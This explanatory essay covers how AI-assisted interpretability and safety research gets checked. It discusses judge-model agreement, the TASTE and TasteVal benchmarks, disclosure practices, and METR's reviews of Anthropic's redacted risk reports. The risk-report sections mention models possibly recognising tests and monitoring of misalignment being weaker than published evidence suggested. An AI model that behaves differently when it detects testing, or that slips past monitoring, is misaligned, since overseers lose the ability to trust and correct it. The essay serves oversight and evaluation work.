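These models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted what they had observed. They failed more often at validating these hypotheses, because their plans were incomplete, their code crashed or they never resolved the question. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Stronger models released since then probably write code that crashes less often. Poor plans may be harder to fix, because a plan has to include a test that can distinguish between rival explanations. An agent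 that is good at proposing hypotheses but poor at testing them would add to the backlog of unchecked claims.

The agent did fairly well on one natural circuit, which adds three numbers in Meta's Llama 3. Using Claude, it correctly explained eight of the ten components. Khan and colleagues suggest using such agents to stress-test existing analyses and look for mechanisms people missed. This seems sensible, because a person can check a specific objection much faster than a whole analysis.

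### Judging research without an answer key

No program can check which of two research proposals is better in the way that Lean can check whether a proof is valid, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses experts' preferences as the correct answers. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then scored them again after discussing them with a colleague. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. A model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

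The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so this was only narrowly better than chance. The other models all scored within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%.

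Baig and colleagues found that when both proposals in a pair answered the same research question, models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, although their instructions said not to focus on that. This lowered their scores. Removing the question raised models' scores on these 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs, whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18.

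TASTE measures whether models can predict experts' preferences. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research, so a model could lose marks for correctly disagreeing with the experts. The experts agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions and without selecting for confidence, so the 77% applies only to fairly clear cases. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion, and thought that Fable 5 had too little opportunity to think and search.

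Models look much better when they are scored on the results of experiments. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model receives one of eight AI research problems and designs a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent runs. The benchmark measures how much computing the model needs to match the best human expert's score on that task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). According to thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken first place, though some of its score may come from leaked information, and the writer Gwern sees serious problems with the benchmark.

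The best model on TasteVal beat the experts, while the best model on TASTE fell well short of them. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, but feedback probably matters a great deal. In TasteVal, a model with a bad idea soon gets a bad result and can change course, whereas in TASTE it gets no feedback. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in biology gave similar results. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying the model was "highly capable" at literature review and computational analysis, but a poor judge of what was new or important.

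An agent can answer some questions about a label by running tests, which give feedback like TasteVal's. For example, it can check whether "denial" predicts a feature's activations by running new texts through the model. Other questions, such as whether a bluff in a party game counts as deception, are more like TASTE, because the only available answers are people's judgments.

### When models share their errors

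Researchers often try to make up for unreliable judges by asking several and accepting what they agree on. As with a second automated test, this works well only if the judges make different mistakes.

Suppose three models check 1,000 labels, half of them wrong. Each model approves every correct label and 20% of the wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three approve a wrong label 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so they unanimously approve 500 correct labels and about four wrong ones. Now suppose each model still approves 20% of the wrong labels, but there is a shared 15% that all three approve, and only their remaining mistakes are independent. They then unanimously approve about 75 wrong labels.

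| Who has to approve the label | Wrong labels approved | Share of approved labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 100 | 17% |
| Three models with independent errors | 4 | 0.8% |
| Three models with mostly shared errors | 75 | 13% |

In the last case, the second and third models remove only a quarter of the wrong labels that the first approved. Adding 100 more models with the same weakness wouldn't remove the other three quarters.

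Repeated runs of one model tend to miss the same errors. On SPOT, o3 found an average of 18.4% of the errors in a single run. If every error had been equally hard to find and the runs independent, four runs together would have found 56% of them (1 − 0.816⁴). They found 37.8%, because some errors were much harder for the model than others and it kept missing them.

Using models from different companies only partly prevents shared mistakes, because the models learn from much of the same text. In Haklay and colleagues' experiment, Claude proposed explanations and GPT-5 judged them, but both could recall the same published circuit. If that publication had contained a mistake, Claude could have repeated it and GPT-5 could have marked it correct.

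High agreement can hide errors like this. In *Retractions Revisited* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 sorted 16,663 retraction notices by whether the paper involved fraud. They disagreed on only 297, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.945, and a third model settled those. If both models had mistaken vague wording about unreliable data for fraud in the same 1% of notices, their agreement would have been just as high. That 1% would be 167 papers, or 11% of the 1,540 classified as fraudulent.

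Researchers can test whether judge models share errors by comparing their scores with people's on a sample. Khan and colleagues had two people score the agents' explanations of 17 components without knowing which model had produced them. Comparing the lower human score with the lower judge-model score gave a kappa of 0.76 for descriptions of components and 0.80 for accounts of whole tasks. This is better evidence than agreement between the judge models alone, but the sample covers only ten of the 84 circuits.

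The sample should include claims that all the models approved, because disagreement between models doesn't reveal the errors they share. In the example with 1,000 labels, a random check of 50 unanimously approved labels would find about six or seven wrong ones if the models' errors were mostly shared, and most likely none if the errors were independent.

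## Publishing so that outsiders can check, even when evidence is private

People and AI systems can check only the evidence they have access to. If a company reports only that a feature of its model detects deception with a score of 0.9, outsiders can't reproduce the score, let alone test another interpretation of the feature. More complete papers would solve part of this problem, but some evidence is too dangerous or commercially valuable to publish, so outsiders have to rely on someone who has seen it.

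### What a checker needs

The table uses the denial feature, which somebody has labelled "deception", to show what a checker can do with each kind of information.

| What the authors disclose | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact claim and its scope | Choose the right test, since "detects deception" could mean that the feature is active during lies or that the model needs it to lie |
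| Data | See whether every lie in the test was a denial |
| Code | Find bugs, and choices that the paper leaves out |
| Access to the model | Try new texts and interventions |
| Prompts, including those for AI explainers and judges | See whether the wording suggested the answer |
| Number of attempts | Work out how good a result luck alone could produce |
| Failures | Look for a pattern, such as a kind of lie that leaves the feature inactive |
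| Rejected alternatives | Start with the rivals that nobody has tried |
| Record of revisions | See whether the authors changed the claim after they saw the results |

Researchers can easily leave out the number of attempts because the finished result looks the same without it. Suppose they test 20 useless labels on 100 texts each, and each label has a 50% chance of being right about any given text. The best of the 20 will score about 59% on average.

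Access to the model is the hardest thing to replace. Anthropic released versions of its natural language autoencoders for open models, but most outsiders can't run one on Claude Opus 4.6, the model that produced the readings about unspoken suspicion of tests.

### The list applied to one study

*Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale's study of how circuits vary with the analyst's choices, nearly meets the whole list. It limits its claim to one model and one task, and a separate section names conclusions readers should not draw, such as that the circuits are no better than random ones. The model and the software library are public. Mahale also published the program that turns each circuit into a statement. The program uses no language models, so that variation in their output wouldn't mix with variation in the circuits.

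Mahale's study accounts for every attempt, including all 220 failed runs of the discovery method that crashed. Mahale left the bug in place because the library itself was being tested. The quality threshold then removed 13 of 3,960 analyses under one measure of success and 3,083 of 3,960 under another. Someone who saw only the 7,561 surviving analyses would not know how much the removal rate differed between measures.

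Mahale also tested whether the high flip rate came from the choice of categories for circuit size. Nine other ways of dividing the circuits by size gave rates between 70% and 77%, close to the original 73%. Before the main run, Mahale wrote an abstract for each of the two possible outcomes, so that neither could later be presented as a surprise. A dated file lists every departure from the plan and whether Mahale decided on it before or after seeing the result it affected.

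Other researchers still had little time to criticise the plan, because Mahale fixed the thresholds on 6 August and dated the paper 12 August. Disclosure also can't settle what the results mean. Mahale says the two most common statements contradict each other, but readers can use the published circuit sizes to argue that they don't.

### Review that continues after publication

Peer reviewers usually read a paper before it is published, but many of the best objections come later. Lan and colleagues want interpretability researchers to build a public platform where anyone can post a replication, a failed attempt or a small counterexample at any time. Researchers already share such comments on forums, Discord servers and social media, but the comments are hard to find there and may disappear. For example, the report that the experts in *TASTE* spent only about ten minutes on each proposal is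 in a LessWrong comment. The benchmark's users should know this, but few will see the comment.

The platform would also host guidelines that researchers could debate and revise, with evidence attached. Lan and colleagues' examples include running a method on a random network, reporting negative cases, and following a probe with an intervention. They cite precedents in other fields, such as MIAME, which lists the minimum information biologists should report about experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once.

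Software would then record what each claim depends on, down to the particular experiment or plot, much like the map Ma proposes. If somebody showed that an assumption was false, the system would mark the claims that rest on it as dubious and alert people who follow those claims. Lan and colleagues suggest having AI agents trace these dependencies and rerun code, with people checking the output. They also want the system to estimate how likely each claim is to be true.

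Those estimates could easily mislead if the system treated experiments as independent when they share a flaw, such as using the same unsuitable texts. The links between claims would be useful even without the probabilities.

The larger difficulty is finding reviewers. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that checking a small part of someone else's paper takes time and earns little prestige. They propose public profiles where reviewers can build a reputation, and credit for partial contributions, as programmers get on GitHub. This could attract students and newcomers, but it could also reward people for posting many shallow reviews, which a language model can write in seconds.

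Volunteers could cover only a small part of the field. If 100 people each gave one day a month, they would supply 1,200 working days a year, enough for 120 two-week replications. Lan and colleagues have not yet recruited users for the platform and plan to test the idea through surveys and workshops.

Shared guidelines also encourage box-ticking. A team could satisfy "run a null baseline" with a single random network, or "use an intervention" with texts in which every lie is a denial. Lan and colleagues say guidelines should be minimum requirements, not proof of quality, and that researchers should keep revising them. But regulators and companies will probably want a stable list they can say they have followed. Lan and colleagues leave open who would govern the guidelines and how anyone would enforce them.

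Other projects share parts of this aim. Second Look Research aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety studies in one place. ARBOR, a project by David Bau's laboratory, lets researchers post questions about reasoning models, find collaborators and share partial results. A replication service will be most useful if it does more than rerun the original code. For instance, an exact rerun of the coset experiments on the card networks would have seemed to confirm the coset account. Wu and colleagues tested the clock networks and showed that this evidence was weak.

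### The dispute over a CRISPR-like system

Records of prompts and attempts matter even more when two groups report the same discovery. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had set up a molecular biology laboratory, where Claude agents read the literature and propose hypotheses for human scientists to test. It also announced the laboratory's first discovery, which it described as a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. About 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours to find it.

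According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, the agents found a pattern of repeats around a known enzyme, not an entirely new sequence. Anthropic says nobody had described this pattern before. Other biologists can check that the pattern exists by looking at the same sequences. Calling it a "system" goes further, because the word implies the parts work together.

As of early October, nobody knew what it does. In a widely shared post endorsed by the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, a biologist wrote that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. Anthropic worded its comparison with CRISPR cautiously, saying only that the pattern was reminiscent of the one that led to gene editing. But CRISPR became famous for what it does, so the comparison encouraged readers to expect something similar. Finding a promising pattern among millions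 of sequences is still useful because it helps scientists decide where to run their experiments.

It is harder to tell who found it first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by a team there. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that the team had shared that work with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

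Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team can't access them (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). If so, the Copenhagen conversations could not have reached the agents through training or through the biology team. But that does not address Mestre's suggestion about human guidance. The full prompts and a log of the staff's decisions during the search would help to settle that question. Dated files from Copenhagen could show when the team there made its finding.

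If the two groups worked separately, their agreement is good evidence that the pattern is real and not an error in one group's search. It is weak evidence about function, because both groups could have found the same meaningless pattern in the same databases. If information passed from one group to the other, biologists could still confirm the pattern from the sequences, but Anthropic could no longer claim that its agents had found it unaided. Only laboratory experiments can show what the enzyme and repeats do, and a team not involved in either search would be best placed to repeat those experiments.

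### Evidence that only an evaluator sees

Biologists can at least look up the DNA sequences, but much of the evidence about the safety of AI models stays inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of this evidence could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to show the evidence to outside evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. One of them is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

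Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers don't want. One of the argument's eight main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. No instrument can check this directly, and the report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

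Anthropic gave the public a redacted version of its Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using no other evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers say Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes but did not change their conclusions.

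Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement is therefore fragile, because those limits shrink as models become more capable.

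Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, and could not have discovered the mistake. Readers still can't judge the withheld examples for themselves, but they have some reason to trust the reviewers, who criticised the report severely although Anthropic could have blocked the review.

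Evaluators can also catch ordinary errors. In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. The survey was meant to help show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate and said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

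METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how much redactions can hide. It drew on a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public report had said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

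METR's own estimate also depended on how it analysed the data. Brinsa reports that, in METR's main analysis, the models' benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR used other evidence to reach its overall judgement of roughly 2, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't assess for themselves whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

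Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. This is a reasonable concern, since publishing the details could worsen the risk under review. METR recorded McCandlish's reasoning without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

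Anthropic announced better terms for evaluators on 15 October, three weeks before the November review appeared. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The company can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted content. The METR employees still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Without the architecture, an evaluator would struggle to repeat a circuit analysis. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers still need approval to publish.

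Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But the company still chooses them, as experts quoted by Reuters point out, and an evaluator that loses access can't do its job. One improvement would be to let a body that the company doesn't control choose a second evaluator. Both could examine the same private evidence and submit sealed conclusions, much as the four translators of Assyrian did in 1857. Readers still wouldn't see the evidence, but they would learn whether competent people who had seen it agreed.

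### What the EU AI Act requires

Companies choose whether to admit evaluators, but EU law requires some documentation. *Explanation Multiplicity* quotes passages from the EU AI Act that require providers of high-risk systems to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and to assess the technical measures people need to interpret the outputs. People subject to certain automated decisions also have a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

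None of these passages mentions circuits. A provider could describe a loan system's general logic by explaining what information it uses, how engineers trained it and how its score leads to a decision. But if the provider also uses a circuit to explain why the system behaves as it does, an inspector who repeats the analysis with different but defensible settings might reach a different explanation.

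Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when such an explanation is stable enough to submit. If π* is the share of defensible analyses that give the most common statement, and α is the tolerance for disagreement, the rule is

π* ≥ 1 − α

With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the analyses must give the same statement. Mahale tried statements for inspectors and for affected people, each at three levels of detail, and none passed. The simplest statement for an affected person came closest. It had only two possible versions, and the more common one appeared in 73% of analyses.

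The rule comes from Mahale, not from the Act. It is also fairly lenient, because if 80% of analyses give the same statement, two analyses chosen at random can still disagree up to 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). The study tested a small model that completes sentences with names, so it can't show how stable explanations of a real loan or hiring system would be.

If a regulator prescribed every setting, all analysts would produce the same statement, but it would be no more likely to be true. A provider would be more honest to report the disagreement. In Mahale's study, 48% of the analyses placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, 44% in late layers and the rest in the middle. An inspector could learn from these figures not to rely on any one location.

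Someone whose loan application was refused wants to know which facts led to the refusal, and would learn nothing useful from a circuit. The provider can instead test this by changing one fact in the application, such as the applicant's income, and running the system again. Two analysts who make the same change to the same system should get the same answer, though they may still disagree about which changes are fair to compare.
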